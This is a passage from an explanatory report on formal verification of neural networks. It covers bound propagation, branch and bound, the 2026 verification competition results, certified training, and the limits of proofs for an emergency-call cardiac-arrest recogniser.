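To prove a claim, a verifier needs a limit that the output can't exceed. The simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in turn. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that $y \le 2.5$.

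The bound is weak because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same $x_2$. It allows $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ to equal 2 at the same time, which is impossible because the sum reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the difference only when $x_2 = -1$.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. When the ReLU's input $z$ lies between −2 and 2, its output is never above the line $(z+2)/2$, which runs from 0 at $z = -2$ to 2 at $z = 2$. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

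$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 3. More generally, if $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the upper line is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. In a deeper network, the verifier combines such lines through all the layers until it has a bound that depends only on the inputs.

When a later layer subtracts a ReLU's output, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line $az$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of $a$ affects how tight the bound is. If the example subtracted its second ReLU instead of adding it, $a = 1$ would give an upper bound of 3, while $a = 0.5$ would give 2, the true maximum. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to a method that improves these slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves weights.

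These bounds never understate the largest possible output, so a bound below the limit proves the claim. The method is therefore sound, meaning that any claim it reports as proven is true, provided that the program implements it correctly. But a bound above the limit doesn't show that the claim is false. So far in the example, the attack has reached 2 and the best bound is 3, so it is still unclear whether $y$ can exceed 2.5.

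### Splitting the problem into cases

The straight lines lose accuracy because a ReLU bends at zero. If the verifier knows whether the ReLU's input is positive or negative, it can use an exact formula instead. There are two ReLUs in the example and therefore four cases:

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y$ becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | $2x_1$ | 2 |
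| Positive or zero | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, so $y$ never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. Within each case the network is a weighted sum, so standard methods for linear problems can find its maximum quickly, even with thousands of inputs.

A verifier can often avoid going through every case by using branch and bound. It splits one ReLU, calculates a bound for each half and splits again only where the bound is still too high. In the example, if $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, $y$ equals the second ReLU alone, which can't exceed 2. This half needs no further work. If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive or zero, using the straight line for the second ReLU gives

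$$y \le (x_1 + x_2) + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3$$

This is still too high, so the verifier also splits the second ReLU and gets a maximum of 2 in both cases. It completes the proof with three final cases instead of four.

The saving can be much larger in a bigger network, because closing one branch early removes every case below it. Developers therefore work hard to get good bounds sooner. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including each case's conditions, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, in the bounds. A later addition to the tool removes parts of the input set that the verifier has already ruled out. The tool's developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this can reduce both the problem size and the running time by more than half on some proofs that a control system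 is stable.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into four strips of width 0.5, plain interval arithmetic is enough to prove the claim. For $x_2$ between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 1.5 and the second at most 1, so their sum is at most 2.5. The other strips give the same bound. This works well when there are few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four pieces makes 1,024 boxes, but cutting each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image the same way would make more boxes than any computer could check. For large networks, verifiers usually split ReLUs instead.

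### Why verification can take so long

Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. If a verifier needs a millisecond per case and can't close any branch early, it takes about 17 minutes to check a network with 20 undecided ReLUs and about 35 years to check one with 40.

The number of undecided ReLUs depends on the specification as well as the network. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative for the inputs in $X$, the verifier doesn't need to split that ReLU. Local robustness is therefore usually easier to prove for small distances, where fewer ReLU inputs can change sign. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used networks rewritten so that more of their ReLUs were undecided. The rewritten networks computed exactly the same function as the originals but were harder to verify.

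Katz et al. (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with many logic and scheduling problems, there is no known method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one, or ruling out all of them, can be extremely slow.

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 when both are 0, so a single ReLU can calculate "a or b". By combining many such units, an engineer can build a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

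NP-completeness only concerns the worst case, though. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built in this way from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved all of them. NP-completeness means that no one can promise verification will always be quick, but a service can't use it to judge whether a particular network is too hard to verify.

Katz and colleagues also developed Reluplex, a verifier that avoids many of the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output. At first, these variables don't have to satisfy the ReLU function, so the output might be 1 when the input is −3. Reluplex then repairs these mismatches one at a time and splits a ReLU into cases only when the repairs don't resolve it. In the experiments, many of the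 ReLUs never needed splitting.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. There are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

Each network takes five numbers that describe the movements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One option is "clear of conflict", which means that the drone can keep to its course, and the other four are turns. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks they checked always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never advise it if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

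Engineers can write these specifications because the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and direction. "Far enough away" becomes a minimum distance, and the set $X$ contains every input beyond it. Nobody has a similar way to define the set of all sound recordings in which a caller describes a cardiac arrest.

The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing tools. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original experiments these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each, and three verifiers solved all 186. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47, so the prototypes violate some of the properties.

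The results also show how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a quick method that calculates linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties and gave no answer for the other 85.

### The 2026 verification competition

Thirteen tools took part in the competition in 2026. The organisers ran them all on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and none if it ran out of time or gave no answer. It lost 150 points for an incorrect result, so guessing would raise its expected score only if it guessed right more than 15 times out of 16.

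The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A tool that wrongly reports a proof receives no penalty if nobody finds a counterexample.

The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks with a total of 3,373 problems. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored a proportion of that, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

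| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, and in 2024 according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The places below it have been less stable. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Its 2026 result shows how severe the penalties are. It solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in one benchmark, but 86 incorrect or unsupported answers cost it more points than it had earned, so it scored zero there.

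Two people at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, using mostly the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came within 3% of a tool that builds on years of published research. But it uses methods from that research, including the slope adjustment described above, and one of its developers, Stanley Bak, had worked on verifiers for years. So the result doesn't show that someone without that background could do the same.

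A service should read the scores with some caution. They are relative, so a tool gets 100 for doing best on a benchmark even if it leaves many problems unsolved. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, alone or with others, and several of the organisers develop competing tools. However, the organisers published the problems and results, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

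The teams also supplied the settings for their own tools. An engineer at a dispatch centre is unlikely to know how to tune α,β-CROWN for a new network. SuperSimple's developer entered it partly to show what someone without specialist knowledge could expect, and the tool solved fewer than half of the problems.

### Which networks are within reach

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the main competition had 138 million weights and classified photographs, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of them allowed only one pixel to change, so most of the ReLUs stayed either active or inactive for every allowed input. A benchmark on the stability of a controller for a small drone used a network with just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties.

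The benchmark closest to emergency calls uses two small text-classification networks, each with 128 ReLUs. One recognises requests for medical advice, and the other recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. To make a specification, the designers made many versions of a sentence, for instance by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing. They then took the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the versions. The network had to give the correct answer everywhere in the box.

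α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of these problems. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to 662, or 61%, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist attacks within such boxes. This doesn't mean that 61% of the sentences had a rewording that fooled the network. Most points in a box don't correspond to any of the rewordings, and many may not correspond to any sentence at all. Engineers could apply the same method to the text classifier in the Copenhagen recogniser, but it would leave out the network that turns speech into text.

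Language models are much harder to verify. They use an arrangement of layers called a transformer, which is harder to bound than a network of ReLUs because it multiplies together quantities that depend on the input. One benchmark contains two transformers that classify images, deliberately limited to about 70,000 weights each because full-sized ones are so difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 properties. A less successful tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, and no other tool produced a counterexample. The language models that talk to callers commonly have billions of weights.

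Memory is another obstacle, since a verifier has to store bounds for every layer. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a way to verify a network in parts. The verifier first proves that the outputs of one part always lie within a certain set, then uses that set as the input to the next part. Choosing the set is the difficult step. In the two-input example, a verifier that recorded only that each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2 would again get a bound of 4. Duong's method therefore refines the sets repeatedly. On 140 specifications for seven networks, it proved nearly seven times as many properties as leading verifiers.

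### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify instead of building a better verifier. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example, while certified training also reduces an upper limit on the error across all the small changes to that example that the specification allows. This limit is commonly calculated with interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat millions of times.

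The two-input network shows why this works and what it costs. Give $x_2$ an adjustable weight $w$:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + wx_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - wx_2)$$

The original network has $w = 1$. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, the true maximum of $y$ is 2, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of $2 + 2w$. Training that penalises this bound tends to make $w$ smaller. At $w = 0.25$ the bound is 2.5, and interval arithmetic proves the claim without splitting. But the network also responds less to $x_2$. When $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output drops from 1 to 0.25. If $x_2$ carried useful information, the network is now less accurate.

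Engineers can soften this trade-off by combining two measures of error. The networks in a 2026 benchmark on certified training came from a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{error under attack} + \lambda \times \text{interval bound on the error}$$

The error under attack comes from the worst input that a gradient-based attack can find, so it tends to be too low, while the interval bound tends to be too high. Increasing $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes proofs easier but usually lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

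The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. A distance of 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 2, which is hard to see. Ladner and colleagues report each network's standard accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. They also report its certified accuracy, which is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. They gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

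| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks trained only for accuracy usually classify well over 90% of these images correctly. The standard-width network trained for changes of 2/255 is several percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, but the proofs cover about two thirds of them. At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images, and the proofs cover only about a third of the test set.

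Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. For the standard-width network at 2/255, the true share of images that are correctly classified and robust is between 66.04%, if none of the undecided images are robust, and 72.62%, if all of them are. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but a better verifier could settle the undecided images and show that it is more robust than the standard-width network.

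Checking the wide network's 1,433 undecided images at 2/255 one after another on a single machine would also take more than 16 days, because each check times out only after 1,000 seconds.

The competition drew 60 problems of varying difficulty from these four networks and two similar ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and Vibecheck 33. SuperSimple solved 11, all by finding counterexamples.

A service considering certified training for a recogniser would have to weigh the proofs against any lost accuracy. If the training lowered the Copenhagen recogniser's sensitivity by five percentage points, it would miss about 56 more of the trial's 1,110 cardiac arrests. The training would be worthwhile only if small disturbances in the sound were already causing more misses than that. The service could estimate that number by adding recorded line noise to its test calls and counting the alerts that disappear.

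## What a formal proof does not cover

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. Even a correct proof may not establish whether a system in a dispatch centre's control room will help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. The specification may not express what the centre wants, and the deployed network may compute something slightly different from the function. The proof also doesn't cover what people and other equipment do with the network's output. Some networks may be too large to verify at all.

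### Specifications that stand in for the real requirement

Nobody can define the set of calls that describe a cardiac arrest, so engineers prove a substitute property, usually local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's output. The value of the proof depends on how well those small changes match the differences between real calls.

The 2026 competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, shows how large the mismatch can be. Its specifications are the 30-dimensional boxes described in the previous section, each drawn around several versions of a sentence.

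Suppose, for simplicity, that each sentence becomes two numbers. Three versions of "he isn't breathing" give (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7), so the box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in one direction and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the other. A caller who says "his chest isn't moving" might produce (0.7, 0.6), which is outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. The corner (0.6, 0.5) is inside the box, but perhaps no sentence produces it. In that case, a counterexample there is a fault that no caller can trigger. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so a few dozen versions of a sentence leave almost all of them empty.

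A box can also contain a sentence with the opposite meaning. Changing one letter turns "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing". If both fall inside the box, the specification requires the network to give the same answer for both, so a network that meets the specification must be wrong about one of them.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured a similar problem with images in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They ran α,β-CROWN on a network that reads handwritten digits and got 695 counterexamples. They inspected these themselves and judged that in 79 of them, the altered image did resemble the digit the network gave as its answer. That is 11.4% by their own counts, though they report 12.86%. They then loosened the specification to accept any digit that at least three of nine other networks gave for the original image. This raised the number of images with a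 successful proof from 294 to 307, with no change to the network.

A proof about a substitute can still be useful if the centre knows how much of the real requirement the substitute covers. An engineer could ask people who have never seen the boxes for 500 new ways of saying that someone isn't breathing, and count how many fall inside them. If 300 do, the proof covers about 60% of such wordings, and the rest need ordinary testing. Some requirements need no substitute because they can be stated exactly. One is that the score never falls as the caller becomes more certain that the patient isn't breathing, though this covers only a small part of what makes a recogniser good.

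### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers model a network's calculations with exact real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of operations depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs the computer processes at once.

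*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack that exploits sums whose results depend on how they are computed. The researchers added a unit that performs such a sum to a digit-recognition network. With one result the network works normally, and with the other it misclassifies nearly everything. On a graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. The researchers then ran eight verifiers, two of them from the CROWN family, in ten configurations. Every configuration missed at least two of the planted faults.

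Those faults were deliberate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also examined networks that nobody had tampered with, using a fast kind of certificate. The certifier calculates a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the gap between the highest score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is $m$, the decision can't change within a distance $\varepsilon$ as long as

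$$m > L\varepsilon$$

With a gap of 2, a constant of 5 and a distance of 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which leaves 0.5 to spare. Rounding can falsify the certificate only if its errors use up that 0.5. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the distances people use in practice found none among the certified test images.

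Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to the output of every unit in its last hidden layer and having the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the certificates stay the same, but the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the network's 9,549 certificates were now false. A network for colour photographs, altered in the same way, had 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of its total.

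Murray's remedy is to add an allowance $r$ for rounding, so the test becomes $m > L\varepsilon + r$. In the example, an allowance of 0.000001 makes no difference. If tampering raises the allowance to 1, the right-hand side becomes 2.5 and the certifier refuses the certificate. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it rejected few good ones except on the colour photographs. It works only for simple layered networks with activations such as ReLU, which excludes most speech recognisers. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is separate code and has no such proof.

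Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs. One program tests the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which should never fall as $x$ rises but falls very slightly just above $x = 15$ in 32-bit arithmetic. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%.

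For a network that a centre trained itself, rounding is probably a much smaller worry than paraphrases the proof doesn't cover. A centre that buys its network can't rule out altered weights as easily, so it should ask for certificates that allow for rounding. It should also fix the hardware, number format, software library and batch size, and repeat the proof if any of them changes. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to need strong assumptions of this kind.

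### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, though rounding still causes disputes. In earlier verification competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only if a small tolerance was allowed, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to meet its conditions exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. Suppose a counterexample has to push the output to 2.5 or above. If the output is 2.51, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. An output of 2.49995 falls short by less than the permitted 0.0001, so the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

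A false proof is much harder to catch than a false counterexample, because there is no input to run through the network. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs.

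Problems with known answers can reveal mistakes in a verification tool. The SAT ReLU benchmark, built from logic puzzles, has 50 networks with a counterexample and 50 without. SoundnessBench includes problems with planted counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them has made a mistake. The benchmark of small transformers offers little protection against such mistakes, because its designers removed most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. That is one reason to be cautious about the 200 proofs that ACT reported on that benchmark.

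The competition's error counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false answers, so they don't measure false proofs alone. Agate's count of 955 is largely due to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are about 3.4% of its scored answers. A centre that relies on a single proof would want better evidence than a low error count on problems other than its own.

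It could get that evidence from a verifier that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. In the previous section's two-input network, $y = x_1 + x_2$ when $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and $x_1 - x_2$ is negative. A violation in this case would need $x_1 + x_2 > 2.5$. The written proof for this case only needs to list the two inequalities to add, $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. The checker adds them, gets $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$, and confirms that no violation is possible. A full proof is a tree of such cases, and the checker also confirms that the tree leaves none out.

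*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if numerical errors lead the verifier to a false conclusion, its proof fails the check and the user gets a warning. Someone still has to trust the checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker is simple enough to verify, which is rarely true of the verifier. The verifier Marabou already produces such proofs. Its original checker was written in ordinary C++, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement with formal guarantees.

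The main obstacle is proof size, because a proof may need an entry for every case split the verifier made, and there may be no way to keep all such proofs short. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that verifiers have to switch off some speed-ups while recording a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents an algorithm that shortens proofs by 37–82% on average and cuts checking time by 30–88%. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually. A checked proof would make the verifier's bugs harmless, but it would still cover only exact arithmetic unless it also allowed for rounding.

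### How far proofs reach into language models

It is impossible to check every possible text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, works with 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of just ten tokens.

Verifiers therefore calculate with sets, as they do for other networks. Many use zonotopes, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines by a centre and a list of directions. The set contains every point you can reach by multiplying each direction by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. In the two-input network, the pairs $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$ form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). It excludes the impossible point (2, 2), which interval arithmetic includes. Each layer of a transformer distorts the set, and the verifier has to enlarge the zonotope so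 that it still contains every possible value. After many layers, the zonotope may be too large for the verifier to prove anything.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a related method to the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It aimed to show that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text shift slightly. For shifts of 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 texts. But attacks overturned some of the certificates, so the researchers raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2. The certified share fell to 40%, and the attacks no longer succeeded on any of 150 texts, 100 of which the researchers had run through a smaller model. This result is closer to a test than to a proof, because a failed attack doesn't show that a certificate is true. By the formula for sample size, 150 texts without a successful attack can at best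 rule out a failure rate above 2%.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would guarantee little about how a voice agent behaves. Only 50,257 lists of numbers stand for tokens, so almost none of the shifted inputs correspond to text a caller could produce. Each certificate also covers only one next token, so a 50-token reply to one wording of one request would need 50 certificates. In addition, many services have the model choose its tokens partly at random.

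Some methods are becoming able to handle larger models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies memory as the practical limit, because standard programs must hold all of a network's weights and bounds on one processor. It adapts techniques used to train large models to spread these over several processors. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal from NeuralSAT's developers for verifying large GPT models. Murray mentions recent work that certifies models with a billion parameters using constants like $L$. These methods let engineers prove local properties of larger networks, but they don't supply a specification for "transfers every caller who describes an emergency".

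A service may not need to verify the language model. The designers of safeNLP suggest using small verified networks to screen each message before it reaches a larger model. A centre could focus its proofs on a filter that decides whether to pass the caller to a dispatcher, and the language model would handle only the calls the filter lets through. The filter would still have the problems with boxes and paraphrases described above.

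### Sensors, people and feedback

A network's output often affects its next input. If an alert prompts the dispatcher to ask about breathing, the caller's answer changes the transcript, and the recogniser calculates a new probability from it. A proof about the network alone takes each input as given, so it can't show what happens as outputs and inputs keep affecting each other.

For some physical systems, engineers can prove properties of the whole loop. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition in which four tools analysed 12 systems with neural controllers. In one, a network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. The car in front suddenly brakes, and over the next five seconds the gap between them must never fall below

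$$10 + 1.4v$$

where $v$ is the speed of the car behind. At a speed of 30, the required gap is 52. The verifier starts from a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds what the network could do. It then uses the equations of motion to bound where the cars could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats this 50 times. Every bound is a little too wide, and the excess carries over to the next step. If each step widened the set by 5%, it would be more than 11 times too wide by the end, so the tools put much of their effort into keeping the sets tight.

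Closed-loop proofs can include a person. Another of the 12 systems advises a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on. After some advice, the pilot may choose from several accelerations, and the proof has to hold for all of them. But in the model, the other aircraft always flies level and straight towards the pilot's own, so a proof wouldn't cover one that starts to climb. The tools can also introduce small differences between the model and the system. One of them, immrax, can only analyse a network that responds continuously, but the car's network acts every tenth of a second.

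Nobody has equations that predict how an emergency call will unfold, as equations of motion do for a moving object. A proof that the Copenhagen network was locally robust would not have made dispatchers act on its alerts or prevented the downtime. The centre could still verify some of the ordinary software around the network, for example that it either displays every alert within two seconds or warns staff that it can't.

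### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying this approach to AI systems in general. Developers would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable. They would also need a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The car-following problem is a small example, with the equations of motion as its world model and the minimum gap as its specification.

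Suppose a network assigns ambulances, and the service requires that the chance of having none free stays below 1%. The world model assumes that each ambulance is busy 60% of the time, independently of the others. With ten ambulances, the chance that all are busy is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so the system meets the requirement. On an icy night each ambulance might be busy 80% of the time, which raises the chance to about 11%. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to that night because the ambulances are busier than the world model assumes.

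Critics regard this as the proposal's central weakness. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of the physical world, especially of living things, aren't accurate enough to support strong guarantees, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions in the detail such proofs would need.

Supporters can answer that a world model may contain ranges instead of single values. If the model allows each ambulance to be busy up to 80% of the time, the proof covers the icy night as well, and the service could monitor the actual figure and stop relying on the guarantee if it rises above 80%. However, the service would then need 21 ambulances instead of ten. Even then, the calculation assumes that ambulances are busy independently of one another, which would be false during a major accident. A written world model at least lets other people find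 and dispute such assumptions, which is harder when a developer hasn't written them down.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme on similar ideas. The approach looks most promising where good physical models already exist, such as for vehicles and power grids. For the cardiac-arrest recogniser, the world model would have to describe what frightened people say when someone collapses. The obvious way to build that model is to train another network on recorded calls, but the proof would then depend on that network's accuracy.

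## Finding the cause of a network's error

A network that has passed its tests will eventually miss an emergency, and the service will want to know why. Suppose a man calls a service that uses a recogniser like Copenhagen's and says of his wife, "She was talking to me a minute ago. Now she's making a snoring sound and she's gone grey." The network's estimated probability of cardiac arrest peaks at 0.38, below the alert threshold of 0.50, so the dispatcher sees no alert. Two months later, the service matches its calls against the registry and finds that the woman was in cardiac arrest.

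### Replaying the call

The engineer first checks that the recogniser processed the call, since downtime caused the one in Copenhagen to miss a quarter of calls. If it did, the engineer runs the saved audio through the same version of the system and compares the new probabilities with the logged ones. If the replay peaked at 0.80, the weights would probably not be the cause, and the engineer would look for something that was different during the live call, such as an overloaded server that dropped part of the sound. Here the replay peaks at 0.38 again.

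The next step is to go through the stages in order, replacing each stage's output with a better version where possible and rerunning the stages after it.

| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Replay a cleaner recording of the same call | Peak of 0.39 |
| Transcript | Give the classifier a transcript typed by a person | Peak of 0.44 |
| Classifier | Compare its output on the typed transcript with the true outcome | Too low for an arrest |
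| Threshold | Rerun last year's calls with a threshold of 0.35 | This call raises an alert, but so do 900 more false ones |
| Display | Read the log of the dispatcher's screen | The system sent no alert, so the screen had nothing to show |

The speech recogniser had turned "snoring" into "storing". Correcting the word helps, but not enough to trigger an alert, so most of the fault lies in the classifier. A lower threshold would have caught the call, but the threshold affects every call, and one miss is a poor reason to change it. If the log had shown that the system sent an alert but the screen never displayed it, the fault would be in ordinary software, which engineers can debug line by line.

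Checking one stage at a time can miss faults that act together. In another call, a cleaner recording might raise the peak from 0.38 to 0.45, which is still below a lowered threshold of 0.48. Adding a typed transcript to the cleaner recording might raise it to 0.63. The engineer should therefore try combinations of changes before ruling out any stage.

### What the service must have recorded

None of this is possible unless the service has kept the right records. It needs the audio exactly as the recogniser received it, because the ordinary call recording may come from a different point in the telephone system. It also needs the transcript and probability at each update, the threshold in force, and the times when the system sent and displayed any alert. It needs the exact versions of both networks and the surrounding software, as well as details of the hardware, because rounding can differ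 between machines.

For a voice agent built on a language model, the list also includes the full instructions, any documents the agent looked up and its actual replies. The replies matter because a rerun may produce different ones, even at temperature zero. If the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model the agent used, the engineer can't rerun it but can still read the records.

Storing the recordings is cheap. At 8,000 one-byte samples per second, a year's 130,000 five-minute calls take up about 310 gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern because the calls contain medical details, but a service that deletes the recordings before the registry is ready can't investigate its misses.

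### Scoring the words that moved the output

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. The simplest way is to delete a phrase and rerun the network. If the network gives the typed transcript a probability of 0.44, and 0.71 without "She was talking to me a minute ago", that sentence lowered the probability by 0.27. However, the shortened transcript may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change comes from the text being unusual.

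Other methods use the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. In the first section's small network, the missed call had $x_1 = 1$ (not breathing) and $x_2 = 1$ (talking), and the score was −2.25. At that point the score rises by 5 for each unit of $x_1$ and falls by 5.5 for each unit of $x_2$. But the gradient describes only very small changes. At $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0$, both hidden units are inactive and both slopes are zero, so neither input appears to matter, although raising $x_1$ to 1 would trigger an alert.

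Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$ to the actual input $x$:

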